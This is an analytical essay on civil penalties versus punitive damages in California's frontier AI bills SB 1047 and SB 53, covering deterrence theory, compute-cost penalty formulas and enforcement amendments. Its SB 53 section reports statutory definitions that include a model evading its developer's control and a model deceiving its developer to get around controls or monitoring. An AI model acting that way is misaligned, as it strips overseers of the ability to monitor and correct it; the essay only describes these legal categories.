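# Civil penalties in state frontier AI laws as an alternative to punitive damages

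## What civil penalties and punitive damages are, and why catastrophic risk strains both

American civil law can make a wrongdoer pay more than compensation through civil penalties or punitive damages. A civil penalty is money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to the state under a statute, without a criminal conviction. Punitive damages go to a private plaintiff, on top of compensation, to punish the defendant and deter others. Several states have put civil penalties into laws or bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, and have left it to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, to sue. They could have relied on juries to award punitive damages instead. If having to compensate victims won't make an AI developer careful enough, should a legislature and an attorney general add the extra sum, or should a jury?

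People who work on AI law disagree about how much private lawsuits can do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law (the law of private suits over injuries) should mostly serve as a "gap-filler" until the state regulates AI properly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, rejects that ranking. He thinks liability directly addresses the main policy problem, which is that developers put risk on people outside the company. A civil penalty falls somewhere between regulation and tort. The state writes the duty and brings the case, as in regulation, but the pressure on the company comes from the prospect of having to pay, as in tort.

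### Who sues, who decides and who keeps the money

The table sets the two remedies beside ordinary compensatory damages, the money that makes good an injured person's loss.

| | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sues | The injured person | The injured person | In the frontier AI laws, the attorney general |
| What the plaintiff must prove | A legal wrong that caused the loss; more likely than not | In California, also malice, oppression or fraud, by clear and convincing evidence | A breach of the statute, usually on the more-likely-than-not test; harm only if the statute requires it |
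| Who sets the amount | Usually a jury, from evidence of the loss | Usually a jury, with review by judges | The legislature sets a ceiling or formula; the court picks a sum within it |
| Who keeps the money | The injured person | The injured person | The state |

California Civil Code section 3294 allows punitive damages in cases that don't arise from a contract if the plaintiff proves "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual civil test. Malice includes "despicable" conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, even without a wish to hurt anyone, according to the law firm Shouse Law Group's summary of the statute.

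Diamond (1997), in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages for Reckless Disregard*, likewise describes the general rule that punitive damages are for outrageous behaviour and should not be triggered by an accident resulting from mere negligence. A developer whose safety tests were sloppy but whose staff honestly believed the model was safe would probably owe only compensation. A developer whose executives read a test report warning of mass casualties and released the model anyway would be much more likely to face a punitive award.

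Their rank as executives matters because section 3294 limits when an employer can owe punitive damages for an employee's act. The employer can owe them only if it knowingly kept on an unfit employee in conscious disregard of others' safety, authorised or ratified the act, or was itself guilty of oppression, fraud or malice. In a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have had that knowledge or given that approval. If an engineer hides a bad test result from management, the company may owe compensation but not punitive damages.

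Under a related section, jurors can't see evidence of the defendant's finances until they have awarded actual damages and found oppression, fraud or malice (California Civil Jury Instructions, 2017). Judges can then reduce the jury's punitive award. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court struck down a punitive award as unconstitutional and told lower courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm, and how it compares with civil penalties for similar conduct. A low statutory fine can therefore give a defendant an argument for a lower punitive award. The plaintiff receives whatever remains of the award, which Sharkey (2003), in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, treats as a windfall because compensation has already covered the loss.

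An attorney general who seeks a civil penalty usually has less to prove than a plaintiff who seeks punitive damages. Unless the statute requires proof of malice or of a victim, she only has to prove the breach. But she can't seek more than the statute allows, however bad the conduct was, and the maximum penalties in the frontier AI laws differ widely.

### How large the extra sum should be

In the simplest economic model, compensation is enough, so any sum beyond it needs a justification. Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the model. A company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, a(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm h. Society does best when spending on care plus expected harm, x + a(x)h, is as small as possible.

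Under strict liability, the company pays h for every accident it causes, careless or not. Its own expected cost is then also x + a(x)h, so it picks the best level of care without anyone telling it what that level is. Under the more common negligence rule, the company pays only if its care fell below a standard that the court sets. If the court sets the standard correctly, the company meets it, because that is cheaper than being liable. Under strict liability, charging more than h makes the company overspend on precautions and do too little of the activity.

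All this assumes that the company always pays when it should. Often it doesn't. Victims may not know who hurt them, or may find a lawsuit too expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If p is the probability that a court holds the company liable, the total it pays when caught should be:

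**total liability = h / p**

Suppose the harm is $100 million and the chance of liability is 25%. Total liability should be $400 million, with $100 million to compensate the victims and $300 million on top. The company then expects to pay a quarter of the total, which equals the harm. With compensation alone, it would expect to pay $25 million, so it would save money by skipping a $50 million precaution that would prevent an otherwise certain accident.

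Shavell points out that on this theory, a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay a multiple of the harm, but a firm that causes harm in plain view should not. The firm's attitude isn't part of the formula. Polinsky and Shavell also mention a second rationale, to strip people of the illicit gains they get from malicious acts. Calandrillo (2012) concludes that deterrence doesn't justify making reprehensible conduct a condition of punitive damages, and that defendants should pay them even without egregious behaviour if they have escaped liability before, by design or by luck. He also warns that huge awards for merely offensive conduct can deter too much.

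Section 3294 bases punitive damages in California on how culpably a company acted, not on how likely it was to escape liability. A careless company owes no punitive damages under the statute even if it was hard to catch, while a malicious one may owe a lot even if it was certain to be caught. Both considerations support a larger award when a company hides what it knows, because concealment is evidence of malice and also lowers the chance of liability. Without such overlap, a plaintiff who relied only on h/p, the harm divided by the chance of liability, would lose the claim for punitive damages.

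The multiple is the same whoever receives the money, so a legislature could build it into a civil penalty. Shavell gives two reasons to prefer the state as recipient. First, a family that loses a child suffers terribly, but the loss usually doesn't create a matching need for money, so damages large enough to deter would over-insure the family. The law can avoid this by setting damages at the financial loss and adding a fine, paid to the state, that brings the injurer's total up to the full harm. Second, if the extra money goes to the state, plaintiffs have no reason to spend too much on litigation to win it. In both arguments the fine is added to damages and doesn't replace them.

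Polinsky and Shavell stress that punitive awards against corporations often fall on shareholders and customers rather than on the employees who were to blame. A civil penalty against an AI company would have the same problem.

### Why catastrophe breaks the formula

The multiplier corrects for companies that escape paying because nobody catches them or nobody sues. After a catastrophe, everyone may know which company caused the harm, but the company may escape paying the full cost because it doesn't have the money. If a court is nearly certain to find the developer liable, p is close to 1 and the formula adds almost nothing to the award, even though the developer never faced anything close to the full cost.

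A defendant that can't pay a judgment in full is "judgment-proof", and the part it can't pay doesn't deter it. In Shavell's model, a company whose assets y are smaller than the harm h chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + a(x)y, where a(x) is the probability of an accident. Harm beyond y costs the company nothing. If a developer has $20 billion in assets and its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, a precaution that halves the risk is worth $5 billion to society but only $100 million to the developer (half a percent of its assets). The developer would therefore expect to lose money on the precaution if it cost more than $100 million.

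A multiplier can't fix this, because it increases the damages a company owes without increasing its assets. It also makes the problem arise at smaller harms. In the earlier example, a company worth $200 million could have paid the $100 million of compensation in full, but it could pay only half of the multiplied $400 million, so its expected payment would stop at $50 million.

Negligence rules deter somewhat better. A company that meets the standard of care owes nothing, so even one with limited assets may prefer to comply unless those assets fall well short of the harm, as they would in a catastrophe. If proper care cost the developer more than $1 billion, ignoring the standard would be cheaper, since its expected loss is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million.

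Insurance doesn't fill the gap by itself. Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover, $90,000 of which is for losses the person would never have paid. Companies have the same reason to under-insure. Some AI harms would also be uninsurable because they are so large that no insurer or company could pay for them. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible, and it includes human extinction among the possible harms. In the worst scenarios, no court would be left to hear a claim, so the chance of liability would be zero and the punitive damages formula, which divides by that chance, would give no answer.

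So the timing of the payment matters as much as its size, because liability imposed only after a catastrophe can't take more than the company has left, and the catastrophe may have destroyed the company. A legislature would want catastrophe-scaled deterrence, meaning liability large enough to make a developer weigh the full expected harm from a catastrophe it might cause. Some of that liability has to come due before any catastrophe. Shavell shows why with a tax on risk. Suppose a firm with $100,000 in assets releases pollution that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm could pay only a tenth of that harm if it occurred, but it could easily pay the expected harm of $10,000 in advance.

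Private lawsuits have trouble intervening that early because a plaintiff normally needs an injury before suing. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his own argument, Weil identifies two more obstacles in current law, the need to prove negligence and tight limits on punitive damages. He proposes awarding punitive damages after near misses, incidents that did limited harm but showed that the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe.

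A civil penalty can come earlier still, since a statute can penalise a failure to test or report before anyone gets hurt. But the legislature then has to estimate both the size of the harm the failure might cause and its probability, without the actual losses a court can count after an accident. If it guards against error by setting a low ceiling, the penalty deters less. Shavell likewise argues that legal doctrines capping damages at what anyone could have expected lead to too little care and too much of the risky activity. A penalty also needs its own multiplier if the attorney general will discover only some of the breaches.

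### Four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation

Law and economics scholars have long compared suing after harm with setting rules beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice depends on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

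For AI, differences in knowledge mostly favour liability over regulation. A developer knows its own model and costs better than a state legislature does, and strict liability lets it use that knowledge to choose precautions, whereas regulation relies on the state to choose the right ones. Regulation also tends to govern how carefully a company does something, but not how much of it the company does. A duty to test each new model, for example, does not limit how many models a developer builds.

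Ability to pay, by contrast, favors civil penalties, for the reasons above. So does the chance that a developer will escape suit, at least where victims couldn't trace an injury to a particular model, or where a developer breaks a safety rule but causes no injury. Without an injury there is no victim to sue, and the state is the only likely enforcer.

It is less clear whether administrative cost favors liability or regulation. Liability costs money only when harm happens, which Shavell counts as a real advantage when harm is unlikely, while regulators have to be paid every year. But few companies build frontier models, so monitoring them may be cheap compared with the harm at stake.

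Two considerations weigh against liability and at least one weighs for it, so neither tool is clearly better. Shavell (1984) reaches the same result formally in a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. Regulators lack perfect information, and injurers who might escape suit or run out of money take too little care, so society generally does better using both liability and regulation. A state that adopts civil penalties therefore has no economic reason to close off private suits, but it must decide how much of the extra sum the penalty should cover and what to base the penalty on.

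## SB 1047: a penalty set as a share of training cost

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that based its main civil penalty on the cost of the computing power used to train an AI model. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it to prevent catastrophes involving the largest models. The Assembly passed it 49–15 (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024), and the Senate passed it 29–9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024), so no court ever applied the penalty.

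The bill covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so as far as the committee knew, no existing model was covered.

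Before training such a model, its developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill banned release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

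### Section 22606 clause by clause

Section 22606 listed what the attorney general could ask a court for. The online archive AGORA includes its wording in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of a late version of the bill.

The Attorney General could sue over any violation of the bill, but the main penalty applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that amounted to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The court could then order the developer to pay up to 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and up to 30% for any later one.

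This trigger was broad in that it had no minimum loss. A violation that caused a few thousand dollars of property damage would qualify, even though the bill's definition of critical harm started at $500 million. But the violation itself had to cause the harm. If a developer failed to publish its safety protocol and a criminal then used the model to attack a hospital's computers, the attorney general would have to show that the failure to publish caused the attack, which it probably didn't.

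How early the penalty could apply depended on the meaning of "imminent risk", which the bill did not define. If a developer skipped tests on a model that could help someone build a weapon two years later, the risk would be hard to call imminent. The attorney general could argue that "imminent" describes only "risk", so any "threat to public safety" would qualify, but a court might not accept such a broad reading.

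Training compute cost meant the computing power used in training, priced at the average cloud rate at the time. A company that trained on its own chips or got a discount from a cloud partner would still have faced a penalty based on the market price. The bill relied on the developer's reasonable estimate of cost to decide whether a model was covered. The penalty clause did not defer to that estimate, so the court could have calculated its own figure.

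Other defendants faced fixed sums. An operator of a computing cluster, a data centre big enough for large training runs, had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The penalty for failing to do so was up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The same clause applied to auditors, but it appears to contain a drafting error. It cited a paragraph requiring developers to publish audit reports, when the drafters probably meant the next paragraph, which banned auditors from knowingly misrepresenting material facts. For retaliation against whistleblowers, the bill used an existing penalty from the state's Labor Code.

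Under SB 1047, the attorney general could also seek injunctions, legal fees, "monetary damages" and punitive damages under Civil Code section 3294. The same official could therefore seek the civil penalty by proving a violation that met the trigger, and punitive damages by also meeting that section's stricter test.

An early draft of SB 1047 provided for damages "to persons aggrieved", but the late text dropped those words, so it was unclear whose losses the attorney general could claim for. The clause directing money to the state's Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund mentioned only civil penalties, so a court would have had to decide whether a punitive award belonged to the state or to the victims.

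The bill gave injured people no private right of action over its safety duties, but it preserved their remedies under other laws. Someone hurt by a model could still have brought an ordinary tort suit and sought punitive damages. The developer might then have faced two demands for punitive damages over the same conduct, and section 22606 had no provision for coordinating them.

Two further provisions dealt with attempts to escape payment. One voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its users in return for access. The other let a court make affiliated companies pay if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. For example, if a developer had put a $500 million model in a subsidiary with $5 million in the bank for this purpose, the court could have made the rest of the group pay too. The second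 provision would have helped with companies that made themselves judgment-proof on purpose, but not with a catastrophe so large that the whole group couldn't pay for it.

Many of the core duties required "reasonable care", and section 22606 listed evidence a court should weigh in deciding whether the developer had taken it. This included the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The list gave no guidance on choosing a penalty between zero and the 10% ceiling. A judge could have considered the same evidence when setting the amount, but the text didn't require it.

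### How the penalty changed between March and August

The percentages stayed the same throughout the versions compared here, while the base and the conditions for paying changed.

| | March 2024 | July 2024 | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base of the penalty | Cost of developing the model, excluding labour | Training compute cost | Training compute cost |
| Ceiling for first and later violations | 10% and 30% | 10% and 30% | 10% and 30% |
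| Did the penalty require harm or an imminent threat? | No | No | Yes |
| Did an injunction require harm or an imminent threat? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Express power to order shutdown or deletion | Yes | Yes | No |

The March version appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April. That version's penalty base could have included the cost of data, failed experiments and equipment as well as the final training run. If a developer spent $300 million on computing power for the final run and $400 million on other non-labour costs, the March ceiling for a first violation would be $70 million. The ceiling would be $30 million if the base were only the cost of training compute.

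The committees' analyses give no reason for the switch. One likely reason is convenience, since a developer already had to estimate training compute cost to find out whether the bill covered its model. Separating the full cost of developing one model from the company's spending on its other models would probably lead to disputes over accounting.

The 3 July draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) based the penalty on the new measure, training compute cost, and still imposed it for any violation from 2026 onwards. A developer that missed the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident could have owed 10% of that cost even if nobody was hurt. The court could also order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model, but only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

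In August Wiener removed the civil penalty for violations that had not caused harm, except where there was an imminent threat. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists a limit on these penalties among the changes to enforcement, and attributes the amendments to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) singles out feedback from the AI developer Anthropic. It also reports that false statements to the authorities would bring only civil penalties, not prosecution for perjury.

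Industry groups had objected to the bill's enforcement scheme from the start. In April, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the penalties "excessively harsh", citing possible criminal liability, the deletion of models and the 10% fine. By June, Wiener had agreed to restructure enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The Los Angeles Times (2024) described the August changes as an attempt to make the bill more palatable to Silicon Valley. The changes didn't win over the bill's doubters in the Senate. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records a 32–1 vote there in May, and the final vote was 29–9.

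The amendments also removed the express power to order a model's shutdown or deletion. The bill still gave courts a general power to grant injunctions and "any other relief" they thought appropriate, and that power no longer depended on harm. A court might still have used it to order a shutdown, though the developer would surely have argued that legislators had removed that option on purpose.

Together, these changes meant that before any harm or imminent threat, the state could order a developer to comply but couldn't penalise it for past violations. This makes a large difference to deterrence. Suppose a required round of tests costs $5 million, the training run cost $500 million, and the attorney general has a 25% chance of discovering skipped tests. Under the July version, the expected penalty for skipping them was up to $12.5 million (a quarter of the $50 million ceiling), so a developer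 that expected a penalty near the maximum would run the tests.

After August, a developer caught skipping the tests would usually just be ordered to run them if no harm or threat had followed. It would pay $5 million a quarter of the time, or $1.25 million on average, plus legal fees. Counting only the penalty, and assuming the state always collected the full $50 million after harm, the developer would expect to save money by skipping the tests unless it put the chance of causing harm above 7.5%. Damages would lower that figure, but in a catastrophe the company could pay no more than it owns.

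The advantage of a civil penalty over a lawsuit is that the state can impose it before anyone gets hurt. The August text of SB 1047 removed much of that advantage. In most cases, the attorney general would have had to wait for an injury, as a tort plaintiff does, and then prove that the violation caused it.

The exception for imminent threats was still significant because in a near miss with no injury, there may be no damages to recover and so no punitive damages. The civil penalty might then have been the only large sum available.

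### What the formula would have charged

If training takes N operations and the average cloud price per operation is k, the ceilings are:

**training compute cost: C = N × k**

**first violation: 0.10 × C**

**each later violation: 0.30 × C**

| Training compute cost | First violation, at most | Each later violation, at most | One first and one later violation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |
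| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million | $200 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $400 million |

The bill covered a model trained from scratch only if the training cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation involving such a model was always above $10 million. The maximum could have been far lower for a fine-tuned model, because the text can be read as counting either the fine-tuning cost alone or the original training cost as well. If a court counted only the fine-tuning, a developer that spent $11 million making a covered model more dangerous would owe at most $1.1 million for a first violation, but the maximum could be ten or a hundred times higher if the court included the original training.

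The bill set an overall limit of $10 million for cluster operators but none for developers. For a developer, a first violation and three later ones would bring the total to 100% of training compute cost. The total would therefore depend on how courts counted violations, and the bill had no rule for this. If a developer ran a model for six months with the same safeguard missing, and two separate incidents followed, a court could count one violation or two. If the training compute cost $1 billion, the second violation would add up to $300 million.

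The bill's coverage and penalty ceiling depend on the price of computing power as much as on the amount used. A run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million when the market price is $1 per 10^18 operations. If the price later halves, a new run of the same size costs $50 million and the bill no longer covers it. A new run of 5 × 10^26 operations would still be covered, but its cost would fall from $500 million to $250 million and the first-violation ceiling from $50 million to $25 million, even though the new model could be just as dangerous as one trained at the old price.

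The Assembly privacy committee saw part of this problem. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have revised the number of operations but not the $100 million threshold, and the committee warned that the legislature might have to change that threshold if computing power got cheap enough. The bill adjusted the dollar threshold each year for general inflation. With consumer prices rising and compute prices falling, that adjustment would have excluded even more models.

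### The case for compute cost

The cost of training compute exists before any accident, and an outside expert can check it. The attorney general wouldn't need to persuade a court that a missing safeguard had, for example, a 0.1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. Once she had proved a violation that met the trigger, she could calculate the maximum penalty from the number of operations and a price list.

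A maximum penalty set as a share of training cost also rises with the industry's spending, unlike a fixed sum. A flat $10 million maximum would equal 10% of the cost of a $100 million training run but only 1% of a $1 billion run. A company that has just bought $1 billion of computing power can probably pay a $100 million penalty, so the state could usually expect to collect it.

In remarks quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, Wiener defended using compute to decide which models needed testing. He argued that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with the computing power used in training. The largest models at the time had used about 10^25 operations, and safety tests on them showed warning signs but no hazardous capabilities yet. He said it was therefore prudent to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations before releasing them. He also stressed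 that the duties would apply only to "a very small handful" of developers.

That reasoning could also apply to the penalty. If more compute makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage, then a penalty that grows with compute also grows roughly with the possible damage. But Wiener conceded that performance on any individual task is less predictable than the average. This is a serious limitation, because the dangers in the bill come from individual tasks, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid's control systems. Even if the argument is right, it supports a penalty that rises with compute but not any specific percentage, and the Senate analysis contains no reason for choosing 10% or 30%.

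The sponsors also argued more generally for penalties of some kind. In Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), Teri Olle, the director of a co-sponsor of the bill, accused large technology companies of having put profits over the public interest for decades. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner whom the Senate analysis quotes in support, wanted legislation "with real teeth". After the veto, Senator Wiener's office said in a statement that AI companies had made admirable voluntary commitments, but that nobody could enforce them.

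### The case against it

Compute cost measures what a developer spent on a model, not the harm the model might do to other people, which is the state's concern. Suppose one company spends $150 million on a model and neglects its safeguards, and the model helps attackers shut down a regional power grid. Another company spends $1 billion on a model with excellent safeguards, but a single lapse lets a thief steal $20,000. For a first violation, the careless company would owe at most $15 million and the careful one up to $100 million.

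A judge could reduce the careful company's penalty, since 10% is only a maximum, but couldn't raise the careless company's penalty above $15 million, however many people the blackout had killed. To recover more, the attorney general would have to seek damages, which do rise with the harm, or punitive damages if she could prove malice. The civil penalty would therefore give a developer no more reason to spend on preventing a very large disaster than on preventing a small one.

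An industry coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce criticised the same weakness in the bill's coverage. It told the Senate committee that the bill wrongly equated a model's size with its risk, and that smaller models could be much more dangerous than larger ones. It also expected the compute threshold to be obsolete within a year. In his veto message, Newsom likewise warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

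Newsom's other objection, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), was that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. The penalty formula has the same gap, because two copies of one model have the same training compute cost even if one drafts emails and the other controls a chemical plant.

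These objections are stronger against the penalty than against the threshold. A threshold has to sort models before anyone has tested them, when compute may be the best information available. By the time a court sets a penalty, it has heard what the developer did and how much harm followed or nearly followed. A state could use compute to decide which developers must test their models, then base any penalties on a measure more closely tied to the danger.

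Compute cost also leaves out much of what happens to a model after its main training run. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights, or internal numbers, of an already "trained" model, which suggests that training was over by then and that later rounds wouldn't add to the penalty base. Yet the Assembly privacy committee's figures show that a small amount of extra training can change a model. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (small pieces of text) by the committee's estimate. That is one 65-millionth of the 13 trillion tokens used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, according to a leaked specification that the committee cited but admitted might be unreliable.

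The committee used these numbers to question when a company that fine-tunes a model should take over responsibility for it, but they also point to a problem with the penalty. A developer could remove a model's safeguards with a trivial amount of computing power, which would hardly raise the maximum penalty even if the court counted every operation. The formula also excluded the computing power a model uses after release to answer questions or carry out tasks. A developer can often get better results by letting a finished model work longer on a problem, and that spending would not have raised the maximum penalty.

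A proportional penalty also gives developers a reason to train with less compute, which might improve safety a little if capability depends on scale. But if a developer builds an equally dangerous model with half the compute, the maximum penalty also halves. If training costs less than $100 million, there is no penalty.

The penalty could be too harsh in some cases, as CalChamber complained, and too weak in others. For a company that had spent $1 billion on training, a $100 million penalty over minor property damage would be severe. The same penalty would be small if the company had caused a disaster, since the bill's threshold for critical property damage was $500 million. Changing the percentage wouldn't solve this, because raising it would make the penalty harsher in minor cases and lowering it would make the penalty weaker in catastrophic ones.

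After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts to design a framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, the following year.

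## SB 53: a ceiling of one million dollars per violation

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law with a much smaller penalty than the one in SB 1047. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) records a 45–7 vote in the Assembly, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists a 29–8 vote in the Senate on the final text. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

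SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, unlike SB 1047. Developers must publish a safety plan, follow it, report serious incidents to the state and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that fails to do so can owe up to $1 million per violation, however much its model cost to train.

### What developers must publish and report

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Unlike SB 1047, it has no minimum training cost, so a model stays covered when computing power gets cheaper. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

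| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
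| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers; for large ones, the ban extends to statements about following their frameworks |

The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. When an incident threatens to kill or seriously injure someone imminently, the developer also has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The ban on false statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

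The framework is the company's safety plan. It must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, whether outsiders test the model and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

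### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Under the law, a "catastrophic risk" must be both foreseeable and material. It is a risk that a developer, through the way it develops, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

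- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information already public in a substantially similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

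A risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53 only if it meets both the harm threshold and the conduct test. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* mistakenly lists the casualty and dollar figures as one way to qualify and each type of conduct as another. On that reading, any foreseeable risk of a model escaping its user's control would be catastrophic, even if the worst likely result was the loss of a single file.

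The cyberattack category is also narrow. If criminals direct a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack probably falls outside the definition because humans are supervising it, even if it causes $2 billion of damage. The developer's framework then wouldn't have to address that risk.

A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone accesses, modifies or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
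- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only critical safety incident that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, the developer doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone gets hurt, and by then it may be too late for the state to act usefully on the report.

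### What section 22757.15 penalises

The penalty is in section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, which is two sentences long. A large frontier developer is subject to a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish a required document, or to send it to the state, in a form that complies with the law;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident as required; or
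- fails to comply with its own framework.

The amount depends on "the severity of the violation" and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

The section doesn't list any factors for judging severity. A court could consider how much danger the violation created, how long it lasted and whether the company acted deliberately. The company would presumably argue that a breach that hurt nobody was minor, but it couldn't avoid the penalty entirely that way. The attorney general doesn't have to prove malice, harm or an imminent threat, and so can act as soon as it's discovered that a company skipped a test it promised in its framework. In this respect SB 53 is stronger than the final version of SB 1047, which no longer included most penalties for violations that hadn't yet caused harm.

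The low ceiling removes much of that advantage. Suppose again that a round of tests costs $5 million and that the attorney general has a 25% chance of discovering that the developer skipped it. The expected penalty for a single violation is at most $250,000. A developer that cared only about the penalty would skip the tests unless it expected a court to count at least 20 violations.

Section 22757.15 doesn't penalise developers for causing harm. If a model helped a terrorist kill 60 people, its developer would owe nothing under the section as long as it had followed its framework, published accurate documents and reported the deaths on time. If it had hidden the deaths from the state, it could owe up to $1 million for failing to report them.

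The section also doesn't penalise a developer for having a weak framework, as long as the developer follows it. The Assembly privacy committee noted that the law doesn't prescribe any particular standards and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that runs nine of the ten thorough tests it promised could owe a penalty, while one that promised a single short test and ran it has complied. This gives developers a reason to promise less or to use vaguer language.

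SB 53 somewhat limits how weak a developer's framework can be. A framework that omits one of the ten required topics doesn't comply, and a company that described a flimsy plan as rigorous might be making a misleading statement. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued in a letter quoted by the committee that without it, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Public frameworks let customers, journalists and rival companies see who has weakened a commitment, but a developer can still do so legally if it publishes the change and a justification on time.

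Section 22757.15 penalizes only large frontier developers. A smaller developer with $400 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents, but the attorney general can't use the section against it if it fails to. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the focus on large companies. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that small entities can build risky models, and pointed out that Newsom's working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

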